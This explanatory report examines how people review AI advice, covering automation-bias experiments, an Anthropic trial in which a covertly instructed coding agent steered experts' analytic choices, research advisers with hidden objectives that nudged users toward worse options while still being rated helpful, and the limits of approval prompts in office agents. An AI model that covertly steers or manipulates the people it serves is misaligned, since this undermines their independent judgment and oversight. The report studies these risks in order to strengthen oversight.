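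*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a summer 2025 experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional. Half the doctors had access to the model's original recommendations. The other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

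Doctors with the original recommendations named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for doctors with the flawed set. But only half of that second group's cases contained an error. If these doctors did as well as the others on the three sound cases, their accuracy *x* on the flawed ones follows from

(90.5% + *x*) / 2 = 76.1%, so *x* ≈ 62%

This is a rough estimate of how often doctors overcame the wrong advice, and it is probably too high. NEJM Journal Watch's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not follow wrong advice they never read. The trial also had no group without AI, so the fall from about 90% to 62% combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the correct advice that the other group had.

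*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice did more damage. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

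This experiment is more like office work than one in which half the advice is wrong from the start, because it opens with a run of correct suggestions. An officer might see fifty sound recommendations before the first bad one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people also defer more as an answer becomes harder to corroborate. Checking the loan refusal takes only some subtraction for an officer who knows about Section 4.2, but most of an afternoon for one who has to read the whole policy.

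### Whether written reasons help

The evidence is mixed on whether seeing an assistant's reasons helps reviewers spot the bad ones, and the results depend heavily on the reviewer. Lenders often ask for assistants that give reasons because they assume it does help.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw twelve images, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Some people saw only the AI's answer and confidence level, while others saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it.

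Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They raised people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points for the answer alone. The explanations rarely described features that weren't there, and more often applied a real medical criterion, such as an irregular border, to a mole that only partly met it.

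The net effect depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of correct answers, *g* the gain in accuracy when the AI is right and *l* the loss when it is wrong, then

average change in accuracy = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

With ten of the AI's twelve answers correct, average accuracy rises by about 7.7 points with written explanations and 4.7 points with the answer alone. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would choose the explanations, even though they led people to accept more of the AI's errors. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would stop improving average accuracy once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

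*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a field experiment on business judgments. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 real entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. Screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual criteria. On criteria that called for judgment, it made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation.

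Lane and colleagues explain that GPT-4 produced both its recommendation and these rationales by the same process of text prediction. The rationales did not record how it had reached the recommendation, so a rationale could be persuasive without revealing anything about the cause of an error.

Following the advice more closely did not lead to better decisions. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues reported that screeners with either form of AI outperformed screeners without it, but that rationales added no further improvement. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), a report on the newest version, gives a less favourable result. Bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read the rationales rejected more entries that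 an independent expert panel thought deserved to advance. The panel's view is a weaker standard than a laboratory test for cancer.

Radiologists, however, seem to have benefited from seeing the model's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats, with its naturally occurring mistakes left in. Where the table gives a range, the rate varied with whether the explanation was sound.

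| What GPT-4 showed | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | Correct diagnoses that radiologists rejected | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 25–31% | 10–19% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 63–80% | 12–25% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 6–9% | +12.2 points |

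The ranked list of five diagnoses did worst, perhaps because it looks complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see it stop considering other diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning did best overall, mainly because radiologists rejected fewer of its correct diagnoses. They still followed almost a third of its wrong ones, about as many as when they saw hardly any explanation.

The figures for wrong diagnoses are uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. GPT-4 also made fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step. That format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

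These experiments may have had different results because some readers could check the reasoning better than others. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan and with their training. A member of the public can't tell whether a border is irregular enough to matter, and a screener has no comparable evidence to consult when GPT-4 calls an idea unoriginal. The loan refusal falls between these cases, because step-by-step reasoning would help the officer find a mistake in adding up the debts but wouldn't reveal the missing exception.

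### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

An assistant can also treat groups differently without any single recommendation looking odd. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people correct this. Its researchers gave AI recommendations on hiring or lending to 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

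*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found much the same when 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations from CVs of matched quality. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of choices. Even some participants who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant shifted their choices, which looks more like anchoring than misplaced trust.

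Reviewers sometimes override a recommendation when they can see that it is biased. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of who would default. When an explanation showed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or non-white, participants were more likely to override it, even though its recommendation would have made the most profit. But participants whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, seemingly because they preferred not to know about any bias. Loan officers who are rewarded for repaid loans might therefore seldom open explanations, even excellent ones.

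### When reviewers reject good advice

Reviewers who resist an assistant also reject some of its correct answers. At the lender, an officer who thinks an applicant seems reliable might override the assistant's sound advice to refuse, and grant a loan the applicant cannot repay.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors diagnostic cases and let half of them use a language model alongside their usual resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources. The doctors with access may have rejected good suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the overall scores don't show which.

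Other trials have found clear benefits. In one reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 92 doctors worked through five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that, among 68 students, those with a language model found the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Students like these would probably misdiagnose far more cases by ignoring the model than by trusting it.

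Letting people inspect an algorithm can lead them to override it wrongly. DeStefano and colleagues (2022) studied staff at a fashion company who received an algorithm's recommendations. Staff sometimes rejected advice from a version they could interpret because they overestimated how well they understood the process behind it. They accepted advice from an opaque version more readily when respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

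How much these overrides matter depends on the assistant's error rate. With *c* again as the catch rate, *f* as the false-alarm rate and *h* as the share of recommendations that are wrong, review reduces the total number of errors only when

*h* × *c* > (1 − *h*) × *f*

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning caught about 70% of wrong diagnoses and rejected about 8% of correct ones. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the assistant were wrong more than about 10% of the time. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer would catch 35 of the wrong ones but reject 76 of the correct ones, leaving 91 errors instead of 50.

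Radiologists reading hard cases probably reject more correct answers than a loan officer would. A rejection can also lead to a second look instead of a final decision. Still, the calculation shows why a fairly good catch rate may not be enough once an assistant becomes accurate. To be useful then, a reviewer has to be very selective about what to override.

### Whether expertise protects

In the mammogram experiment, when the system's advice was wrong, very experienced readers got more than twice as many cases right as inexperienced readers. Even so, the very experienced readers got most of these cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

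Xu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from a second experiment, in which 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Wrong AI suggestions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, even with written explanations. This is weak evidence that doctors catch wrong advice, because their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, which left little room for their accuracy to fall.

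A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and a larger share of the students than of the doctors were deferential. People who knew more about skin conditions were also less deferential. Here too, the measure partly reflects skill at the task, because someone who would have got the difficult cases wrong unaided counts as deferential.

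The protection was weaker when participants saw the AI's diagnosis first. Half of them gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the rest saw the AI's from the start. Among doctors with written explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share who deferred to it by 19 percentage points. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, probably because the AI they deferred to was right most of the time.

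Expertise did not help in every study. In the innovation contest, Lane and colleagues found the same effects among experts and other screeners. The experts were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers, so they knew the competition better than they knew each entry's technology. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI particularly when a task is slightly outside their specialism, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language.

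Even reviewers who are very skilled at a task may not catch an assistant's errors. Requarth describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but a strong reader has more to lose from a mediocre aid than a weak reader does.

Knowledge of AI, a different kind of expertise, seems to protect reviewers less. The doctors in Qazi's study had all taken a course in AI. Requarth also cites an experiment in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school entrance test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

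On balance, reviewers benefit most from knowledge that lets them reach an answer without the assistant. In the loan example, an officer who remembers the exception for debts about to end is better placed to catch the error than a colleague who doesn't, even if that colleague is more senior or can explain how retrieval works.

### From experiments to the office

Loan officers can lose their jobs over bad decisions, which should make them more careful than participants in experiments, most of whom risk nothing. They can also call the applicant, ask a colleague or check the policy, whereas Xu's doctors had to diagnose from a photograph without examining the patient or knowing their history. Some of the catch rates may therefore be lower than a well-run office would achieve.

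Other differences, however, suggest that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in offices than in studies. Researchers include many errors so that they have enough to measure: half of the cases in the Pakistani trial, 30% of the later mammograms and a sixth of the skin images. Errors are rarer in most offices, and rare errors are easier to miss. People can also become less careful when the AI performs well. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports a field experiment in which professional recruiters with a more accurate AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a less accurate one.

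People at work also face time pressure that a 75-minute experiment with six cases leaves out. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a Microsoft survey of people who use generative AI in their jobs. One participant used AI to save time and said there wasn't "much room to ponder over the result". The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. The answers were self-reported, so the survey can't show whether people with more confidence in the AI missed more errors.

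People's reactions to recommendations can also change over months. Darapaneni and colleagues cite research by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool but then drifted back towards their old habits. A short experiment would have recorded only the initial change. Loan officers might likewise begin to ignore the assistant, or they might trust it more with every file that causes no trouble. A lender would have to keep measuring to find out which happens.

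An officer who doubts the refusal would do better to read the policy past Section 4.1 than to ask the assistant whether it is sure. In a later study reported by MIT Sloan, Boston Consulting Group staff tried to validate a language model's suggestions by challenging them. The model repeated its position with more forceful arguments, even when it was wrong.

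## Who makes the decision when several answers are defensible?

The loan refusal was wrong because Section 4.2 settled the question, but many business decisions have no such rule. Suppose a self-employed applicant would also owe £1,080 a month, and the policy compares repayments with "average monthly income" without giving a period. The applicant's income averaged £3,000 over the last three months, which puts repayments at 36% of income, under the 40% ceiling. Over the last twelve months it averaged £2,600, which puts them at 41.5%, over the ceiling. A competent officer could defend either period, because the shorter one reflects current earnings and the longer one allows for an unusually good quarter.

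If the assistant uses twelve months and recommends declining, the officer has no error to catch, so a catch rate can't measure the review. The question is whose preference decides the loan application. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial of that assumption in October 2026.

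### A trial with the agent's preference set by coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference (statistical methods for estimating what an intervention caused) received data from a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. About 40% of the cooperative's members had joined a voluntary advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend or discontinue it. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not defined productivity.

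Participants therefore had to make four choices before they could estimate anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels, adjusting for differences between farms |
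| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The threshold was 3–4%, so the choices could determine what the board heard, much as the averaging period determines the loan decision.

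For each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each choice, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its assigned option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account of the paper, reports that participants did not know about the instructions and that none guessed.

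When an expert and an ordinary agent agree, the expert may have followed the agent, or both may have recognised the better option. Here a coin flip had set the agent's preference, so any tendency to match it had to come from the agent's influence.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance alone would give 50%. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express this as a gap. Let *a* be the share who pick the first option when the agent favours it, and *b* the share who pick that same option when the agent favours the other one. If the two groups are equal in size, then

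share who follow the agent = [*a* + (1 − *b*)] / 2 = [1 + (*a* − *b*)] / 2

The measured gap *a* − *b* was 72 percentage points, which gives 86%. It would have been zero if everybody had ignored the agent.

When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. When it agreed, the rate was 53 points lower, or about 7%. However, KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant did on 77% of the choices, and that on 39% participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This resembles anchoring, except that the agent's first suggestion came with arguments for it.

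IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a fairly large difference between novices and veterans.

### The smaller effect on the recommendation

The agent's assigned preference moved the final recommendation by 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the preference had no effect, about 7% of such trials would produce a gap at least that large, which is more than the conventional 5% threshold. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to +35 points, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a substantial one.

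The effect was probably smaller because the estimate limits which recommendations an analyst can defend. An analyst who has just found a gain of 7% can hardly tell the board that the service missed a threshold of 3–4%. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get participants to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The agent raised the share who did so by 23 percentage points, but this result was not significant either (p = 0.110).

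By that stage the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, its assigned preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is less certain than the 86% because the analysis used a small sample and was not one of the main registered tests. Still, it suggests that an agent can influence a decision through earlier choices, without pushing hard for a particular final recommendation.

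A loan officer could run into the same difficulty. An officer who accepts the twelve-month average sees repayments of 41.5% against a ceiling of 40%, so granting the loan looks like breaking the rules. The officer could have disagreed when the assistant chose the averaging period, but may not have noticed that it chose one.

### What participants wrote afterwards

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting what they had chosen doesn't explain why so few mentioned the agent. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

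The 15% figure doesn't prove that participants who left out the agent were unaware of its influence. People who justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they first heard them. For example, a doctor persuaded of a diagnosis by a colleague will cite the symptoms in the notes rather than the colleague. Nearly half of the participants also did not rate the recommendation as more their own.

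A written justification reveals little about how someone reached a decision. A lender might keep the officer's note ("twelve months used because income is irregular") as evidence of independent judgment, but the officer could have weighed both periods or simply copied the assistant's sentence. KIberblick reports that the researchers drew a similar conclusion about signatures, which organisations treat as proof of independent judgment.

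### How far the result carries

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and participants faced no consequences for poor choices. They knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis.

The hidden instructions are a bigger limitation, because they made the agent push harder for one option than it otherwise might have. The 86% figure could well overstate an ordinary assistant's influence. But the agent did not deceive anyone. Its influence came from what the researchers call "making the case for only one option", and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. The loan assistant also argues for only one option whenever it gives a single recommendation with reasons.

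KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing a method after seeing which one gives the result they want. The delay casts little doubt on the 72-point gap between randomly assigned groups, since few changes of method could create or remove a gap that large. It matters more for results close to the threshold for statistical significance, such as the 17-point difference, which the researchers reported as not significant.

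Analyses done with the agent appeared to be much better than those done without it, but the comparison was small and not randomised. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, with median times of 65 and 90 minutes respectively. According to 新智元, the comparison group was only 11 people, who had chosen to work without the agent. The percentages amount to about 3 analyses out of 50 and 6 out of 11. People who turn down an AI agent may differ in skill or working habits from those who accept it, and Anthropic sells the agent, so this favourable finding needs a randomised comparison before anyone relies on it.

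*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports less favorable evidence on quality from 20 professionals who completed the same data-science hiring assessment with the same agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often left parts unfinished so that they could break the task down and check the agent's output. These participants also chose how much to delegate. The results are compatible with the more favorable evidence, because using an agent could be better than working without one even if handing over most of the work is a mistake.

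Even if the agent did prevent flaws, the board would not know from that who had made the decision. A reviewer looking for serious errors would have passed about 47 of the 50 analyses, including many in which coin flips had determined the main choices.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. The management scholar Nicolai Foss applied this distinction to the Anthropic trial in November 2026, in an essay that *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) discusses at length. In Foss's example, a manager formally approves an investment, but the person who gathered and analysed the information decides in practice.

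Aghion and Tirole's model, published in 1997, explains why a boss would give up control without being forced to. The boss learns enough to choose independently with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. When only the subordinate has learned enough, the boss approves the proposal, provided their interests are close enough to make that better than doing nothing. The boss keeps the right to refuse throughout, but

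probability that the subordinate effectively decides = (1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the officer forms an independent view of the right period for one application in ten, and the assistant always gives an answer. The assistant then effectively decides the other nine, although the officer signs all ten. A stronger right to refuse would not change this, because the officer can already refuse. The officer gains real authority by knowing more about each file, which raises *E*.

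The comparison with a subordinate is imperfect because, as Foss points out, AI agents don't have incentives in the usual sense. An employee who steers an investment usually wants something from it, but the assistant's choice of twelve months may be a side effect of training that nobody at the lender or the vendor intended.

A system can also control a decision by limiting which options the reviewer sees. The procurement director in the World Economic Forum article can reject every supplier on a ranked list, but can't consider one that the system filtered out.

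Foss names three conditions for real oversight: expertise, independent judgment, and effective authority, which includes time and freedom from pressure to approve. He thinks the trial is mostly relevant to independent judgment. Its participants knew the methods and could overrule the agent at any point, yet they mostly adopted its assumptions. Foss warns that reviewers who adopt an agent's assumptions before examining the evidence may add little scrutiny, even if their later review is conscientious.

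### Several approvals from one model

Asking several departments to approve a decision works poorly as a solution if they all use the same model. In a supplementary simulation, according to Heil, an agent without hidden instructions analysed the cooperative's data 123 times and made the same four analytical choices and the same recommendation in 91% of runs. Five choices with two options each allow 32 combinations, so an agent choosing at random would make any particular combination about 3% of the time.

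If three departments each started a fresh run, the probability that all three would receive that same combination would be 0.91³, or about 75%. The staff might then change some of the choices, and a different task might produce more variety. But the simulation shows that an agent can have strong preferences without hidden instructions.

The value of the departments' agreement depends on how they reached it. Suppose the lender's credit, finance and branch teams all recommend refusing self-employed applicants like the one above. Their agreement would show that the refusal doesn't depend on the averaging period if each team had used a different one, but not if the assistant had given all three the twelve-month figure. The minutes would record three approvals in either case. Foss therefore distinguishes multiple approvals from multiple independent evaluations, and the researchers themselves warned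 that teams sharing a model could produce a false consensus.

A single reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists treated an AI's predictions and their own information as statistically independent even when the two overlapped. Similarly, an officer who reads the assistant's summary and then agrees with its recommendation may feel that two readers have reached the same view, when only the assistant has read the file. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so this mistake doesn't always lead people to rely too much on AI.

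Telling each department's assistant to take a different view may not help much. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares coding agents with human research teams that had analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The human researchers' prior beliefs accounted for much of the variation in their results. When the prompt gave two agents an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents did change some individual choices, but not in the pattern found among researchers who held that belief.

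The wording of the question can have more effect. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured what agents believed about three subjects, then had them analyse identical numbers under different framings. Agents reached affirmative conclusions most often when the framing fitted their beliefs and least often when it contradicted them. Two departments could therefore get different answers from one model because they phrased the question differently, and those answers wouldn't be independent evaluations either.

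Uniformity is useful in lending because two applicants with the same earnings should get the same treatment, and they would not if each officer chose their own period. But the lender can get the same consistency by writing a period into the policy, where managers and auditors can see it and object.

### When following the advice is reasonable

One could reply that participants in the trial did nothing wrong. Both options were defensible, the agent argued honestly, and accepting its suggestion saved time. Participants couldn't know about the coin, so they also had some reason to think that a capable agent's preference reflected statistical knowledge. Foss accepts that deference can be desirable, for instance when an agent points to a better assumption. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss who approves a subordinate's proposal acts sensibly.

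This reply is fairly convincing for a technical choice, such as the method of comparison, but much less so for the weighting. Counting farms in proportion to production makes a large farm's gain matter more than a small farm's, and statistical knowledge can't establish whose gain ought to matter more. The board left that question to the analyst, who usually left it to the agent. The averaging period is similar, because a twelve-month rule disadvantages applicants whose income has recently risen, and whether to lend to them is a business policy decision.

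People's willingness to follow advice is also poor evidence that the advice is good. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be best. Advisers with a hidden objective to promote a worse option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 79–87% of participants still called those advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Unlike Anthropic's agent, the advisers with hidden objectives were built to mislead, but participants could not easily tell.

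The law professor Thomas A. Smith raises a longer-term objection in an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). He argues that deferring to better advice can be rational each time and still, over a career, weaken the abilities a person needs to stay in control. Smith expects this particularly where institutions demand a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. Foss has the same worry about junior analysts, who may never learn to compare methods if they routinely accept the agent's choice. Neither argument rests on long-term measurements, which an hour-long trial can't provide.

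### Telling persuasion from deference

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or merely went along with the assistant. An officer who was persuaded uses twelve months because the reasons for it are convincing, while one who went along would have accepted three months just as readily if the assistant had suggested it. Both could repeat the assistant's arguments, so hearing those arguments from an officer doesn't show whether the officer was persuaded.

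A different experiment could test whether people are persuaded by the agent's arguments or defer to its preference. The agent would present the best case for each option, then mark one as its preference by coin flip. If people were deferring, they would choose the marked option, but if the arguments were persuading them, the mark would make little difference.

Researchers could also keep the recommendation fixed and change the reasons. At the lender, an officer who kept accepting "decline" after the reasons for it had become plainly bad would be deferring. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a related design for everyday dilemmas. Participants compared three AI advisers: one that matched both their decision and their reasons, one that matched only the decision, and one that matched only the reasons. They then chose which advisers to consult, which to let draft a message, and which to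 let act for them.

Sincere persuasion may not be enough, however. In the Anthropic trial, people who heard only the case for one option usually chose it, whichever option it was. A participant could be honestly convinced of an option only because a coin toss had decided which case they heard. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough that the system's output has not simply shaped their view. Asking reviewers for their view before they see the system's output might achieve this, although it did not improve doctors' performance in a trial described in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026).

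Turner's standard for signing an analysis is more practical. The signer should be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. For the self-employed applicant, this takes one more division, using the other averaging period. An officer who sees 36% beside 41.5% knows that the averaging period decides the loan, and can choose the period or ask the lender to choose it.

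## Do approval prompts stop an assistant's harmful actions?

The loan assistant can also send the refusal letter, but office software usually makes an assistant ask permission before taking such an action. This request, called an approval prompt, pauses the assistant until a person allows or refuses the action. People can use the prompt to stop a mistake, but many don't. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 86% of 1,053 people approved a plainly dangerous command.

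Assistants can also do more than they could a year ago. *Copilot Cowork Governance* (Heil, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Microsoft announced the general release of "write actions". These let Copilot create, update and delete data in connected apps if the apps' publishers allow it.

### What triggers a request

The simplest rule is to require approval for writing data but not for reading it. When a Copilot agent first uses a plugin, an add-on that connects it to another system, the agent asks the user for permission. According to Microsoft, the agent can then retrieve data without asking again, but any other operation brings up a prompt showing the data it will send. The plugin's developer can turn off the prompt for a tool by marking the tool as read-only, and can also write the prompt's text. The user therefore depends on the developer to label each tool correctly and describe it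 plainly.

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for multi-step office tasks, asks for approval before "sensitive" actions. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork gives sending emails, posting messages, scheduling meetings and modifying files as examples, and Microsoft calls these approvals the product's primary safety mechanism. However, Cowork searches files without asking and runs some background work, such as scripts, without showing the individual steps. The statement in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) that "You approve each action before it happens" is therefore not quite right.

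Companies can build their own agents in another product, Copilot Studio. Microsoft's product roadmap (2026) listed a setting, due in September, that lets the builder require approval for a particular tool, such as one that sends emails or processes payments. The prompt appears when the agent calls that tool, regardless of the agent's instructions, unless the user has already approved the tool for the session.

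In Copilot Studio agents that operate a computer through its screen, the model triggers the requests for human approval. Microsoft warns that it may not trigger one when a person would want it to, and tells companies not to rely on these requests as a "safety fail-safe". The request normally goes by email to whoever built the tool. If nobody answers, the agent stays paused and stops at a deadline, which is safer than going ahead. But at a lender, the builder might work in IT and not know whether the lender's policy supports a refusal.

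Copilot Studio also lets a company place an AI stage before a human one, so that a model approves or rejects each request first. According to Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, by default an approved request moves to the next stage and a rejection ends the process. If a lender used these defaults for loan applications, its officers would see only the applications the model approved, and not any it wrongly rejected. The flow's builder can send rejections to a person instead, and Microsoft recommends human stages for financial transactions and other sensitive approvals.

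### What the officer sees

If the lender used Cowork, the officer would see a preview of the refusal letter and a button marked "Send". Medium- and high-risk actions also carry a risk label, and the officer can open the technical details. The preview would help the officer check the applicant's name and the wording, but it wouldn't show that Section 4.2 was missing.

Denying permission may also stop less than the officer expects. According to Microsoft's user guide for the preview version, choosing "Cancel" makes Cowork skip that action and continue with the rest of the request. Cowork might therefore hold back the letter but still record the refusal and close the file, unless the officer stops the whole task.

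A lender that used Cowork this way would go against Microsoft's advice that customers avoid uses that could have a consequential effect on someone's access to credit.

### Standing permissions

A standing permission lets later actions go ahead without a prompt. In Cowork, the user can choose "Don't ask again", which covers similar actions for the rest of the conversation, and a side panel lists the permissions granted. The user can also click "Approve All" when several requests are waiting. Suppose the officer chooses "Don't ask again" when Cowork wants to email an applicant for a missing payslip. If Cowork treats a refusal email as similar, it can send the refusal later in that conversation without asking.

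Microsoft presents the one-conversation limit as a way to contain the damage from a permission that someone granted by mistake. The limit helps if the officer starts a new conversation for each applicant, but it helps much less if the officer uses one conversation all morning.

In ChatGPT's workspace agents, which companies build for repeated tasks, the agent's builder decides whether users see approval prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists "Always ask" as the default for actions that change something in a connected app. Depending on the app, the builder can switch this to "Never ask" or set different rules for different actions. An officer who uses an agent set to "Never ask" gets no prompt and may not know that one was possible.

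| Product | When it asks | Who can waive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork | Before sensitive actions | The user, for similar actions in one conversation |
| Copilot Studio, tool approval | When the agent calls a tool that its builder has marked | The user, for one session |
| Copilot Studio, computer use | When the model decides that it needs a person | The builder, by removing all reviewers |
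| ChatGPT workspace agents | Before write actions, by default | The builder, for everyone who runs the agent |

OpenAI is stricter with employees who use ordinary ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, members of a company-managed workspace don't get a lasting "Always allow" option, and ChatGPT may refuse some sensitive actions instead of asking for approval.

Builders of workspace agents can also limit what an action may do. For example, OpenAI lets them restrict an agent's emails to addresses at one domain. A lender could restrict its assistant to internal email, so that it could draft a refusal for the officer but could not send one to the applicant. The limit would hold no matter how tired the officer was, but it would not correct errors in the draft.

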